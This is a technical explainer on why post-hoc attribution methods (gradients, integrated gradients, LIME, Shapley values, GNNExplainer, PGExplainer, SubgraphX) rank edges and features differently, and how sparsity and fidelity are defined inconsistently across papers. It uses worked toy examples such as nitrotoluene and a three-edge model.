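# Why explainers of the same model rank edges and features differently, and how the rankings change with sparsity

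## What is an explainer's ranking, and what is a sparsity level?

A post-hoc explainer takes a trained machine-learning model and one of its outputs, and gives each part of the input a score for how much it mattered to that output. A part can be a column in a loan application, a word in a sentence or an edge in a graph. Researchers also score the connections inside a model to find a circuit, which is a subset of the connections that carries out one behaviour. "Post-hoc" means that the explainer is applied after training and doesn't change the model. A self-interpretable network instead picks out part of its input and then predicts from that part. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of this kind.

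Explainers of the same model often give different rankings. *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* (Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues, 2024) shows the edges that four well-known explainers put in their top 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% on one synthetic dataset, and the drawings differ between explainers. Describing such differences precisely requires some terms that the literature uses so inconsistently that a careless reader can mistake a bad result for a good one.

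### From a trained model to a top-k set

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. A molecule can be treated as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Nitrotoluene, for example, is a ring of six carbon atoms with a methyl group attached at one point and a nitro group (one nitrogen, two oxygens) at another. Leaving out the hydrogens, it has ten bonds: six in the ring, one from the ring to the methyl carbon, one from the ring to the nitrogen, and two between nitrogen and oxygen. Suppose a network predicts whether a molecule causes mutations in bacteria, and gives nitrotoluene a probability of 0.90. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) notes that carbon rings and nitro groups may both lead to mutations, so a chemist would have some idea of what to look for.

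A graph neural network makes its prediction by message passing. Each atom starts with a vector of numbers that describes it, and in every layer it collects a message from each bonded neighbour and updates its own vector. After a few layers the network pools the atom vectors into one and turns that into class probabilities. Jena, Shivottam and Mishra (2025), in *QGShap*, write one layer as

$$h_v^{(l)} = U^{(l)}\Big(h_v^{(l-1)},\ \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} M^{(l)}\big(h_v^{(l-1)}, h_u^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

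where $h_v^{(l)}$ is atom $v$'s vector after layer $l$, $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $M$ computes a message and $U$ does the update. A bond matters to the output because messages travel along it.

Given the network and the molecule, an explainer returns an importance score for each bond. Some explainers compute the scores from gradients and others from trial deletions. In an invented example, the scores are 0.91 and 0.88 for the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, 0.74 for the carbon–nitrogen bond, 0.22 for the methyl bond, and 0.52, 0.49, 0.31, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08 for the six ring bonds. Sorting the scores from high to low gives the ranking. The first k entries are the top-k set, so the top-3 set here is the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds and the bond that attaches the nitro group to the ring.

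This involves several choices, starting with what to count. Software usually stores a bond as two directed edges, one for each direction in which messages travel, and an explainer may score them separately. Our ten bonds then become twenty ranked items, and a top-3 set could contain both directions of one bond and only one direction of another. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) treats ranking each direction and ranking each bond as separate settings, and in the second it adds the two directions' scores. It also rounds the number of edges up, so the top quarter of ten bonds is three bonds, and breaks exact ties by the order in which the edges appear in the data.

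The ranking also depends on whether it uses the sign of each score. Some explainers give negative scores to edges that push the prediction down, as *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (2025) discusses. Sorting by signed score puts a strongly negative edge last, while sorting by magnitude puts it near the top.

Some explainers don't rank edges. SubgraphX searches for a connected group of nodes and returns that group, so comparing it with an edge ranking needs an extra conversion step, as Di Mauro and colleagues note. A single number per bond also cannot show when bonds contribute more as a group than the sum of what each contributes alone. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the bonds of the nitro group as an example in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*.

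*GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways to cut a ranking: keep a fixed number of edges, keep a fixed fraction, or keep every edge that scores above a threshold. The top 3 and the top 30% are the same for our ten bonds, but in a protein with a thousand edges the top 30% is 300 edges. A threshold of 0.5 keeps four of our bonds, but it would keep all ten for an explainer whose scores lay between 0.6 and 0.9. Amara and colleagues chose the fixed number because a person can only take in so many edges, however large the graph is. Yuan and colleagues recommend fixing the percentage. Both rules are meant to ensure that the explanations being compared are the same size.

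### Sparsity, counted in both directions

The retained fraction is the share of edges or features that the explanation keeps. Sparsity is one minus the retained fraction, so a higher sparsity means a smaller explanation. The top-3 set of our molecule has a retained fraction of 0.3 and a sparsity of 0.7.

That is the formula in Yuan and colleagues, who average $1 - |m_i|/|M_i|$ over all graphs, where $|m_i|$ is the number of selected features in graph $i$ and $|M_i|$ is the total. (Their prose describes the metric as the fraction selected, which is the reverse, but they also write that higher values are sparser, which agrees with the formula.) Rezaei and colleagues define sparsity as the percentage of edges *kept*, and warn that other papers count the percentage removed. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) also counts edges kept, with "sparsity levels" of 5, 10, 20 and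 50%. Its 5% level is a sparsity of 0.95 by Yuan and colleagues' formula.

Other papers skip the cut and compute sparsity from the raw scores. Dutta, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Interpretations of Protein Language Model Representations via Differentiable Graph Partitioning*, take the share of edges that score below 0.5. Jena and colleagues, who score nodes, take the share of nodes that score below a tenth of the highest score. Tai and colleagues take the average score, so a high value means that the explanation still contains a lot of the graph. The ten invented scores above come out like this:

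| Definition | What "sparsity" measures | Value for the ten bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | share of bonds outside the top 3 | 0.70 |
| Rezaei and colleagues | share of bonds in the top 3 | 0.30 |
| Dutta and colleagues | share of bonds scoring below 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Jena and colleagues, applied to bonds | share scoring below a tenth of the maximum | 0.10 |
| Tai and colleagues | average score | 0.46 |

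From here on, sparsity always means the share removed, with numbers from papers that count the share kept converted to match.

### Fidelity+ and fidelity−

When the correct explanation is unknown, researchers usually grade an explanation by changing the input and measuring how much the output changes. Fidelity+ is the change when the explanation is removed. It tests whether the explanation is necessary, and higher is better. Fidelity− is the change when only the explanation is kept. It tests whether the explanation is sufficient, and lower is better.

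Write $G_i$ for the $i$-th of $N$ graphs, $S_i$ for its explanation, $G_i \setminus S_i$ for what remains without it, and $\hat{y}_i$ for the class that the model predicts on the full graph. The probability form follows the probability $f(\cdot)_{\hat{y}_i}$ of that class:

$$\text{fidelity+}^{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(G_i)_{\hat{y}_i} - f(G_i \setminus S_i)_{\hat{y}_i}\big]$$

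$$\text{fidelity-}^{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(G_i)_{\hat{y}_i} - f(S_i)_{\hat{y}_i}\big]$$

The label form only checks whether the predicted class survives. With $\hat{y}(\cdot)$ for the class that the model predicts on a changed graph, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{fidelity+}^{\text{label}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(G_i \setminus S_i) = \hat{y}_i\big]$$

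$$\text{fidelity-}^{\text{label}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(S_i) = \hat{y}_i\big]$$

In the molecule example, suppose that removing the top three bonds lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.35, and keeping only those three gives 0.84. In probability form, fidelity+ is 0.55 and fidelity− is 0.06. In label form, with the class boundary at 0.5, they are 1 and 0. If the removal had lowered the probability only to 0.55, fidelity+ would be 0.35 in probability form but 0 in label form.

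The details vary between papers here too. Amara and colleagues also define versions that use the true label instead of the predicted one, for users who care more about the data than the model. Yuan and colleagues' probability form can be negative. At a sparsity of 0.7, SubgraphX got a fidelity− of −0.1085 on a dataset of tweets turned into graphs, because keeping only the explanation raised the model's confidence on average. Amara and colleagues take absolute values when they score against the model's own prediction, so a rise in confidence counts against the explainer.

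An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the model's prediction, one group is sufficient because keeping it preserves the prediction, but it isn't necessary because the other group still supports the prediction when it is removed. Dutta and colleagues found this with proteins, where removing the top-ranked edges hardly ever changed the prediction because other sets of edges could support it. Amara and colleagues combine both tests in a "characterization score", the weighted harmonic mean of fidelity+ and one minus fidelity−, which is low whenever either part is low.

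Neither number means much unless the sparsity is reported with it. An explanation that keeps the whole graph has a perfect fidelity− of zero. Tai and colleagues report a case close to this, in which a self-interpretable network got a fidelity− of 0.37% on a mutagenicity dataset but had discarded very little, with an average edge score of 88.66%.

The word "removed" is also ambiguous, because an edge can be deleted from the graph or left in place with its messages silenced. The nitrogen in our molecule has three neighbours, so a layer that divides each incoming message by the number of neighbours gives the carbon's message a weight of 1/3. If the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds are deleted, the nitrogen has one neighbour left and the weight rises to 1, but if only the messages along those bonds are silenced, the weight stays at 1/3. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations give exactly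 the same result for networks that add up unweighted messages. For two common designs whose weights depend on the neighbourhood, they built one ranking with each kind of removal and scored both rankings under both kinds. In 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and network, the fidelity+ gap between the two rankings depended on which kind of removal the evaluation used.

### Papers that swap the names

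Some recent papers swap the two names. Dutta and colleagues define Fid+ as the rate at which the prediction stays the same when only the top edges are kept, and Fid− as the rate at which it changes when those edges are removed. Their Fid− is therefore fidelity+ in label form, and their Fid+ is one minus fidelity−. A Fid− of 0.02 is excellent under the usual definition, but under theirs it means removing the explanation changed almost no predictions.

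Jena and colleagues also swap the names Fid+ and Fid−, and their text contradicts their formulas. They define Fid− as the original probability minus the probability after removal, which is large when the removed nodes mattered, yet they write that a good explainer should have a low Fid−. They define Fid+ as the probability with only the explanation minus the original probability, and they report a value of 1.00. With two classes, the predicted class has an original probability of at least 0.5, so this formula cannot give more than 0.5, and the reported figures must come from some other calculation.

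*GRAFT* (2026) keeps the usual metric names but reverses their direction. Its Fid− is the share of the model's accuracy that remains when the model uses only the selected features, so higher is better. It is safer to check which part of the input a paper removes than to rely on the metric's name.

### Four questions called "stability"

This report uses "agreement", rather than "stability" or "consistency", to mean that two explainers give similar rankings for the same model and input.

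Stability across sparsity, a separate property, is how consistent a single explainer's selection and fidelity remain as the explanation grows or shrinks.

Run-to-run stability is whether an explainer produces the same ranking when it is run again on the same model and input. A method that starts from random numbers may not. Di Mauro and colleagues ran GNNExplainer, which learns its edge scores by optimisation, five times per graph and found that the results often differed between runs.

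To compute their Stability metric, Yuan and colleagues add a few nodes or edges that don't change the prediction, explain the new graph, and measure how much the explanation changes. A lower value means a more stable explanation.

An explainer can do well on some of these and still be worthless. For example, an explainer that ranked bonds by their position in the data file would give the same ranking on every run, and its top 3 would always be among its top 5, but the ranking would contain no information about the model.

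"Stability" and "consistency" also have other meanings. The "class stability" of Dutta and colleagues is how similar the feature scores are for proteins of the same class. The "self-consistency" of Tai and colleagues is whether a self-interpretable network picks the same edges again when given its own explanation as input. Yuan and colleagues describe a "Consistency" metric that compares explanations across model architectures, but advise against it because two good models may have learned different things. Disagreement between explainers of one model also differs from disagreement between equally accurate models. Thackshanaramana (2026) studied the latter in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* by fixing the explainer and varying the model.

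## Why do explainers rank the same edges and features differently?

Explainers disagree mostly because they compute different quantities. An edge's importance could mean how fast the output changes when the edge's weight changes slightly, how far the output falls when the edge is removed, or how much the edge adds, on average, to smaller graphs that lack it. One edge can score zero on one of these measures and high on another, even when every calculation is exact and the model has only three edges.

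### A model with three edges

Let a graph have three edges with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, where 1 means that the edge is present and 0 that it is gone. The model's output is

$$f(a,b,c) = \min(1,\ a+b) + 0.4c$$

Edges a and b are redundant, since either one alone lifts the first term to its maximum of 1. Edge c adds 0.4 whatever the other two do. The first term has the same shape as a two-input network that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use to show where gradients and deletions go wrong. These are the outputs for every possible set of edges:

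| Edges present | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| c | 0.4 |
| a, or b | 1 |
| a and b | 1 |
| a and c, or b and c | 1.4 |
| all three | 1.4 |

The task is to explain the output of 1.4 for the full graph.

### Gradients and deletions

The **gradient** is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. With a and b both at 1, their sum is 2, well past the point where the first term stops growing. A small change to either has no effect, so the scores for (a, b, c) are (0, 0, 0.4) and c ranks first. In most graphs an edge is either present or absent, so an edge weight of 0.99 has no obvious meaning. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) warns that on discrete inputs like these the gradient can be very large, but only over very small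 intervals.

**Gradient times input** multiplies the gradient by the input's value:

$$\text{score}_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input went to zero. All three edge weights are 1, so multiplying by them leaves the scores at (0, 0, 0.4). On tabular data, the multiplication can change the ranking. For the linear model $3x_1 + x_2$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 10$, the gradients are 3 and 1, but gradient times input gives 3 and 10.

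**Occlusion** deletes the input and measures the change directly:

$$\text{score}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without part $i$. Deleting a leaves b in place, so the output stays at 1.4. The same goes for b, and deleting c costs 0.4. The scores are (0, 0, 0.4) once more.

**Integrated gradients** come from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing there". It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

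$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

All three weights grow together from a baseline of (0, 0, 0). The gradient for both a and b is 1 until the weights reach 0.5, when a + b reaches 1, and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. The gradient for c is 0.4 throughout. The scores are therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), and c ranks last. They add up to 1.4, the difference between the output and the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. The gradient and occlusion scores add up to only 0.4, which leaves 1.0 of the difference unassigned.

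### LIME and Shapley values

**LIME**, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, deletes random sets of parts, runs the model on each result, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The coefficients are the importance scores. Write $z$ for a list of ones and zeros that records which parts remain, $f(z)$ for the model's output on them, and $g(z)$ for the linear model. LIME minimises

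$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

where $D$ is the distance from the full input and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as more parts go missing. LIME also limits the explanation to $K$ parts. It chooses those $K$ and then fits their coefficients, so a word's score can change with the number of words the user asks for.

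On the three-edge model we can use all eight sets of edges instead of a random sample. If $D^2$ is the number of deleted edges, and the linear model has a constant term and no limit on its size, then a and b each get a coefficient of $1/(1 + e^{1/\sigma^2})$, and c gets 0.4. At a kernel width of $\sigma = 1$, the scores for a, b and c are (0.27, 0.27, 0.40), so c ranks first. At $\sigma = 2$ they are (0.44, 0.44, 0.40), so c ranks last. The order flips at $\sigma \approx 1.57$. A very narrow kernel reproduces the occlusion scores, and a very wide one gives a and b 0.5 each.

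**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Add the edges to an empty graph in a random order, note how much the output rises when each edge arrives, and average over all orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply the formula to features:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

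Here $F$ is the set of all parts, $S$ runs over the sets that lack part $i$, and the fraction is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. For edge a, the four possible sets are the empty one (weight 1/3, rise of 1), b alone (1/6, no rise), c alone (1/6, rise of 1), and b with c (1/3, no rise). The weighted rises add up to 0.5. Edge b gets the same by symmetry, and c gets 0.4 because it always adds 0.4.

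The number of sets doubles with every extra part, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, gets there by the same kind of regression as LIME with a different weighting:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of parts and $|z|$ the number that remain. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full input, which forces the linear model to match the true output at both ends. For three edges, every other set has a weight of 1/3. Lundberg and Lee prove that a regression with these weights returns exactly the Shapley values if it covers all sets. LIME's weights are a matter of judgement, and in general its coefficients are different numbers.

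| Method | a | b | c | Place of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | first |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | first |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | first |
| LIME, width 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.4 | first |
| LIME, width 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.4 | last |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | last |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | last |

### Explainers for graphs

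Researchers can apply all of these methods to graphs, but the best-known graph explainers have their own ways of scoring an edge.

**Grad-CAM**, which began as a method for images, scores nodes. It takes the node vectors in one of the network's layers and weights each entry by how strongly the output responds to it. Rezaei and colleagues turn this into an edge ranking by averaging the two ends:

$$\text{score}_{uv} = \frac{\alpha_u + \alpha_v}{2}, \qquad \alpha_v = \sum_k w_k h_{v,k}$$

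where $h_{v,k}$ is entry $k$ of node $v$'s vector and $w_k$ is the gradient of the output with respect to that entry, summed over nodes. An edge between two important nodes therefore ranks high even if the message that travels along it makes no difference.

**GNNExplainer** looks for a small weighted graph on which the model still makes the same prediction. It gives every edge a trainable number and squeezes it to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function. It then adjusts the numbers by gradient descent to minimise

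$$-\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big) + \text{penalties}$$

where $A$ is the table of edges, $M$ the table of trainable numbers (the mask), $\sigma$ the sigmoid, $X$ the node features and $\hat{y}$ the predicted class. One penalty grows with the total edge weight, and another pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. Ying and colleagues derive this from an information-theoretic goal: find the subgraph that shares the most information with the prediction. An edge scores high if it survives in a compact graph that is sufficient for the prediction, so GNNExplainer's aim is closer to fidelity− than to fidelity+.

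The strength of the size penalty can change the ranking. A simplified explainer for the three-edge model maximises $f$ minus a penalty for each unit of edge weight. At a penalty of 0.2, edge c adds more to $f$ than the penalty subtracts, so it gets the full weight of 1, while a and b share a total of 1. At a penalty of 0.5, c's weight drops to 0 because the penalty exceeds what c adds to $f$, and a and b still share a total of 1.

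**PGExplainer** trains one small neural network to produce masks for all graphs. For each edge, this network reads the vectors that the graph neural network has computed for the two end nodes, and returns a number $\omega_{ij}$. *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the edge weight during training as

$$e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\omega_{ij} + \log u - \log(1-u)}{\tau}\right)$$

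where $u$ is a random draw between 0 and 1, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights come to a yes-or-no choice. The training loss again rewards keeping the prediction and penalises size. GNNExplainer asks which edges this molecule needs, while PGExplainer learns which kinds of edge the model tends to need across its training graphs. Yuan and colleagues criticise GNNExplainer for lacking such a global view because it fits every graph separately. The reverse weakness is that PGExplainer has to give two edges the same score if their end nodes have the same vectors, even if only one of the edges matters in a particular graph.

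**SubgraphX** scores whole pieces of the graph. It starts from the full graph and explores smaller and smaller connected subgraphs with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that spends more of its trials on branches that have scored well so far. A subgraph's score is an estimated Shapley value in which the subgraph counts as one player and the nodes around it are the others:

$$\phi(G_s) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f(S_t \cup G_s) - f(S_t)\big]$$

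where each $S_t$ is a random set of the surrounding nodes and $T$ is the number of samples. The result is the best-scoring subgraph within a size limit. A bond with little influence of its own can be in it because it connects two parts that have a lot.

### Saturation and redundancy

Two explainers can disagree because they measure different things or because at least one of them has made an estimation error. Unlimited computing time would remove only the disagreements caused by estimation error. The explainers disagree over edge c because they measure different things, since every score in the comparison above is exact.

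That example involves both saturation and redundancy. Saturation means the output has stopped responding to an input at its current value. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 and stays flat from $x = 1$ onwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, but removing the input would lower the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion and integrated gradients both give a score of 1. Redundancy means another part can do the same job. Occlusion handles saturation well when there is only one input, but it gives both members of a redundant pair a score of 0 because it always leaves the other in place.

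Gradient and occlusion agree on edges a and b because these edges have both problems. The two methods agree for different reasons, so a small change to the model can make them disagree. If b were missing and a had a weight of 2, the gradient for a would still be 0, but its occlusion score would be 1.

Someone who wants to lower the output by deleting a single edge needs the occlusion ranking, because only deleting c lowers it. Explaining where the 1.4 came from requires a method that divides all of it among the edges. Even if the method divides the credit sensibly, its two top-ranked edges aren't necessarily the best two to keep, since a and b together give only 1 while a and c give 1.4.

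Shrikumar and colleagues built DeepLIFT to get around saturation. It compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. On their two-input network, it gives each input half the credit, as integrated gradients do. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, because its result depends on the network's internal wiring. Gradients depend only on the function, so part of any difference between DeepLIFT and integrated-gradients rankings may reflect the wiring.

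### Interaction between edges

Two parts of the input interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is there. Ying and colleagues mention tasks in which an edge is important only if another path completes a cycle with it. An explainer that gives each edge a single score has to divide the joint effect among the edges, and different explainers divide it differently.

Chen and colleagues built their explainer, SeeExplainer, around the nitro group. They argue that if an explainer tests the group's two nitrogen–oxygen bonds one at a time, the group's chemical identity is lost and the two scores add up to too little. They call this a synergistic effect.

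SeeExplainer therefore splits the graph into groups before it scores anything. It picks the nodes with the most neighbours as centres and assigns every other node to a nearby centre. It then keeps splitting a group in two as long as the edges-per-node ratios of the halves add up to more than the ratio of the whole. Next it deletes each group, and each edge between groups, and records the fall in the output:

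$$I(g) = f(G) - f(G \setminus g)$$

The explanation consists of everything whose deletion causes a larger fall than the average for a single edge of the original graph.

In the three-edge model, deleting a or b alone doesn't change the output, but deleting both lowers it by 1. By SeeExplainer's formula, the pair therefore contributes far more than the sum of its edges, although a and b are substitutes. If the model needs both edges, with output $ab$, deleting either one lowers the output by 1 and so does deleting both, so the pair contributes *less* than the sum of its edges. A formula based on deletion thus finds an excess for a group when its edges can replace each other. The nitro-group argument is about edges the model needs together, and those show an excess only if we add them to an empty graph, where each alone gives 0 and both give 1. Scoring edges in groups is still useful for both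 kinds of interaction, but a large group score from SeeExplainer is not evidence that the model needs the edges together.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) names these ways of dividing an interaction. A part's pure effect is what it adds when nothing else is present, its full effect is what disappears when only that part is removed, and its Shapley value is a partial effect, in between the two. For edge a in the three-edge model, the pure effect is 1, the partial effect is 0.5 and the full effect is 0. For edge c, all three are 0.4 because c doesn't interact with anything.

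Even methods that divide the whole output among the inputs can treat an interaction differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input and so determines the output. Shapley values give 0.5 to each, because the output is zero when either input is at its baseline. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Integrated gradients and Shapley values agreed on the three edges in our example, but they don't agree in general.

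### Correlated features

Removing an edge still leaves a graph, but a column in a loan application can't be left empty because the model requires a number there. Explainers fill in the missing value in different ways.

Suppose the model is $f = x_1$, which does not use $x_2$, but $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. Both features average 0, and both are 1 in the input being explained. Interventional Shapley values fill in a missing feature with values from the data, regardless of the known features. The expected output when only $x_2$ is known is then 0, so $x_2$ adds nothing in either order and the scores are (1, 0). Conditional Shapley values fill in a missing feature with values consistent with the known features. Knowing $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so the expected output when only $x_2$ is known is 1. The feature that is added first therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over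 the two orders gives scores of (0.5, 0.5).

Both are legitimate Shapley values. The interventional version describes what the model uses, while the conditional version describes which features carry information about the output. Sarpong and Commey recount a dispute over which to prefer. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour the interventional version in almost all cases because using the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland favour the conditional version for risk management because the interventional one tests the model on combinations that never occur, such as $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2 = 0$. The conditional version would badly mislead a user who wants to know whether a lender's model uses a certain column, because it can give half the credit to a column the model never uses.

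Users can't always tell from a method's name which version it computes. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional expectations but estimate them by assuming that features are independent, which amounts to computing the interventional version. TreeSHAP, a fast variant for decision trees, has two settings, one interventional and one that follows the tree's splits. Sarpong and Commey note that the two give different scores whenever features are correlated.

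Graph explainers can also create inputs unlike the training data. For example, deleting one nitrogen–oxygen bond from nitrotoluene leaves a stray oxygen atom, but the network was trained on whole molecules. Its output may therefore reflect how unusual the graph is more than how important the bond is.

### The baseline

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both measure importance relative to a baseline, and changing the baseline can change the scores. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give (0.5, 0.5). From a baseline of (1, 0), they give (0, 1), because only $x_2$ changes between the baseline and the point.

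The three-edge model behaves the same way. If the baseline is a graph that contains only b, then a + b is at least 1 along the whole line, so the gradient for a is always zero. Integrated gradients then give (0, 0, 0.4), the same scores as occlusion, and c moves from last place to first. Both results are valid, because the earlier one explains the difference from an empty graph and this one explains the difference from a graph with only b.

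For edges, absence is a natural baseline, but other data have no obvious equivalent. For images, the baseline is often all black. Integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so black pixels score zero even if the model relies on a black shape. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results with the background frequencies of the four letters, and also by averaging over shuffled copies of the sequence. The baseline also matters for linear models. If the features are independent, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, so a feature with a huge coefficient scores zero for anyone who is average on it.

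### The unit and the output

LIME usually scores an image by super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, while a gradient method scores single pixels. The choice of unit limits what an explanation can show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so listing which patches are present or absent can't explain the prediction.

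The choice of units also changes rankings. If an explainer treats a and b as one unit, even occlusion gives the pair a score of 1 and ranks it above c. Converting unit scores into scores for their members requires another choice. A large region can rank first by its total score and last by its average score.

On graphs, the rankings depend most on whether the explainer scores nodes or edges. Suppose Grad-CAM, which scores nodes, gives the nitrogen of a nitro group 0.8, each oxygen 0.9 and the neighbouring ring carbon 0.2. If each bond's score is the average of its two atoms' scores, the nitrogen–oxygen bonds get 0.85 and the carbon–nitrogen bond gets 0.5. RCExplainer, the method in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021), looks for edges whose removal would change the prediction. On a mutagenic molecule with two nitro groups, it gave the carbon–nitrogen bonds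 the highest weights because cutting one detaches a whole nitro group. A chemist would read both explanations as "the nitro group", but the two methods rank different bonds first.

Explainers, like the fidelity scores of Amara and colleagues, can also target either the predicted label or the true one. Chen and colleagues score the true label and Ying and colleagues usually the predicted one, so on a misclassified molecule the two methods explain different classes. The ranking can also depend on whether we explain the model's numerical output or its yes-or-no prediction. Suppose the three-edge model predicts "mutagenic" when its output is at least 1.2. Only graphs that contain c and at least one other edge reach that threshold, so the Shapley values for the yes-or-no prediction are (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). Edge c now ranks first, although it ranked last when we explained the numerical output.

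### Random sampling and optimisation

Sampling error also makes rankings differ, but unlike the causes above, it shrinks when an explainer runs for longer. Suppose we estimate Shapley values for the three-edge model from 25 random orders instead of calculating them from all six possible orders. Edge a's estimate is the share of sampled orders in which a comes before b. Its standard deviation is 0.1, the same as the true gap between a and c, and c ranks above a or b in about 23% of runs. With 2,500 orders, the standard deviation falls to 0.01 and c almost never ranks above either. LIME, KernelSHAP and SubgraphX all have this kind of error, and it matters most for parts with similar scores.

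Some shortcuts make errors that more sampling cannot fix. Integrated gradients reduce to gradient times input if the calculation uses a single step at the real input and a baseline of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300 steps. On the three-edge model, one step gives (0, 0, 0.4) and many steps approach (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), so (0, 0, 0.4) is correct as gradient times input but a bad estimate of integrated gradients. Gradient times input can also be far off as an estimate of the effect of deletion. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a neuron that outputs zero up to $x = 10$ and $x - 10$ above that. At $x = 11$ the output is 1, and deleting the input would lower it by 1, but gradient times input gives 11, so this input would wrongly rank above one that contributes 5. Likewise, KernelSHAP's independence assumption is an error if the user wants conditional Shapley values, but not if they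 want interventional ones.

GNNExplainer's variation is harder to classify. The method starts from random mask weights, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the objective isn't convex, so different starts can end in different local minima. More optimization steps don't necessarily remove the variation, because several masks may be equally good. In the simplified version with a penalty of 0.2, suppose a starts at a weight of 0.9 and b at 0.7. Both shrink at the same rate until they add up to 1, and end at 0.6 and 0.4. Swapping the starting weights swaps the final ones. The two resulting masks have the same objective value but rank a and b in opposite orders.

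In *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Tao and Tan (2026) studied 25 real molecules that each contain two interchangeable nitro groups. Swapping the groups leaves the molecule unchanged, so the network cannot distinguish them. Integrated gradients gave both groups exactly the same total score, but GNNExplainer gave them different scores, 3.515 and 1.198 in the most extreme molecule. The model's outputs on that molecule's two corresponding subgraphs were identical to the last bit, so the difference between the explainers' scores here gives no information about the model.

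PGExplainer does not need a new optimisation for each graph, but its ranking depends on the graphs it was trained on. In *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), which introduced the method, more training examples made its explanations more accurate and more consistent between runs.

Exact scores can still produce an arbitrary top-k set if some of them tie. At a size of 10 edges, integrated gradients showed only one of the two nitro groups in 6 of Xu and colleagues' 25 molecules, although the two groups had equal scores. (With so few molecules, the true rate could be from about 12% to 43%.) Which group appeared depended on the order in which the software stored the edges. Two common implementations of GNNExplainer also handle ties differently. The original code keeps every edge above a threshold, including both edges in a tie, while the PyTorch Geometric library takes a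 top-k set and may keep only one. Two users with the same model, molecule and scores could therefore report different explanations.

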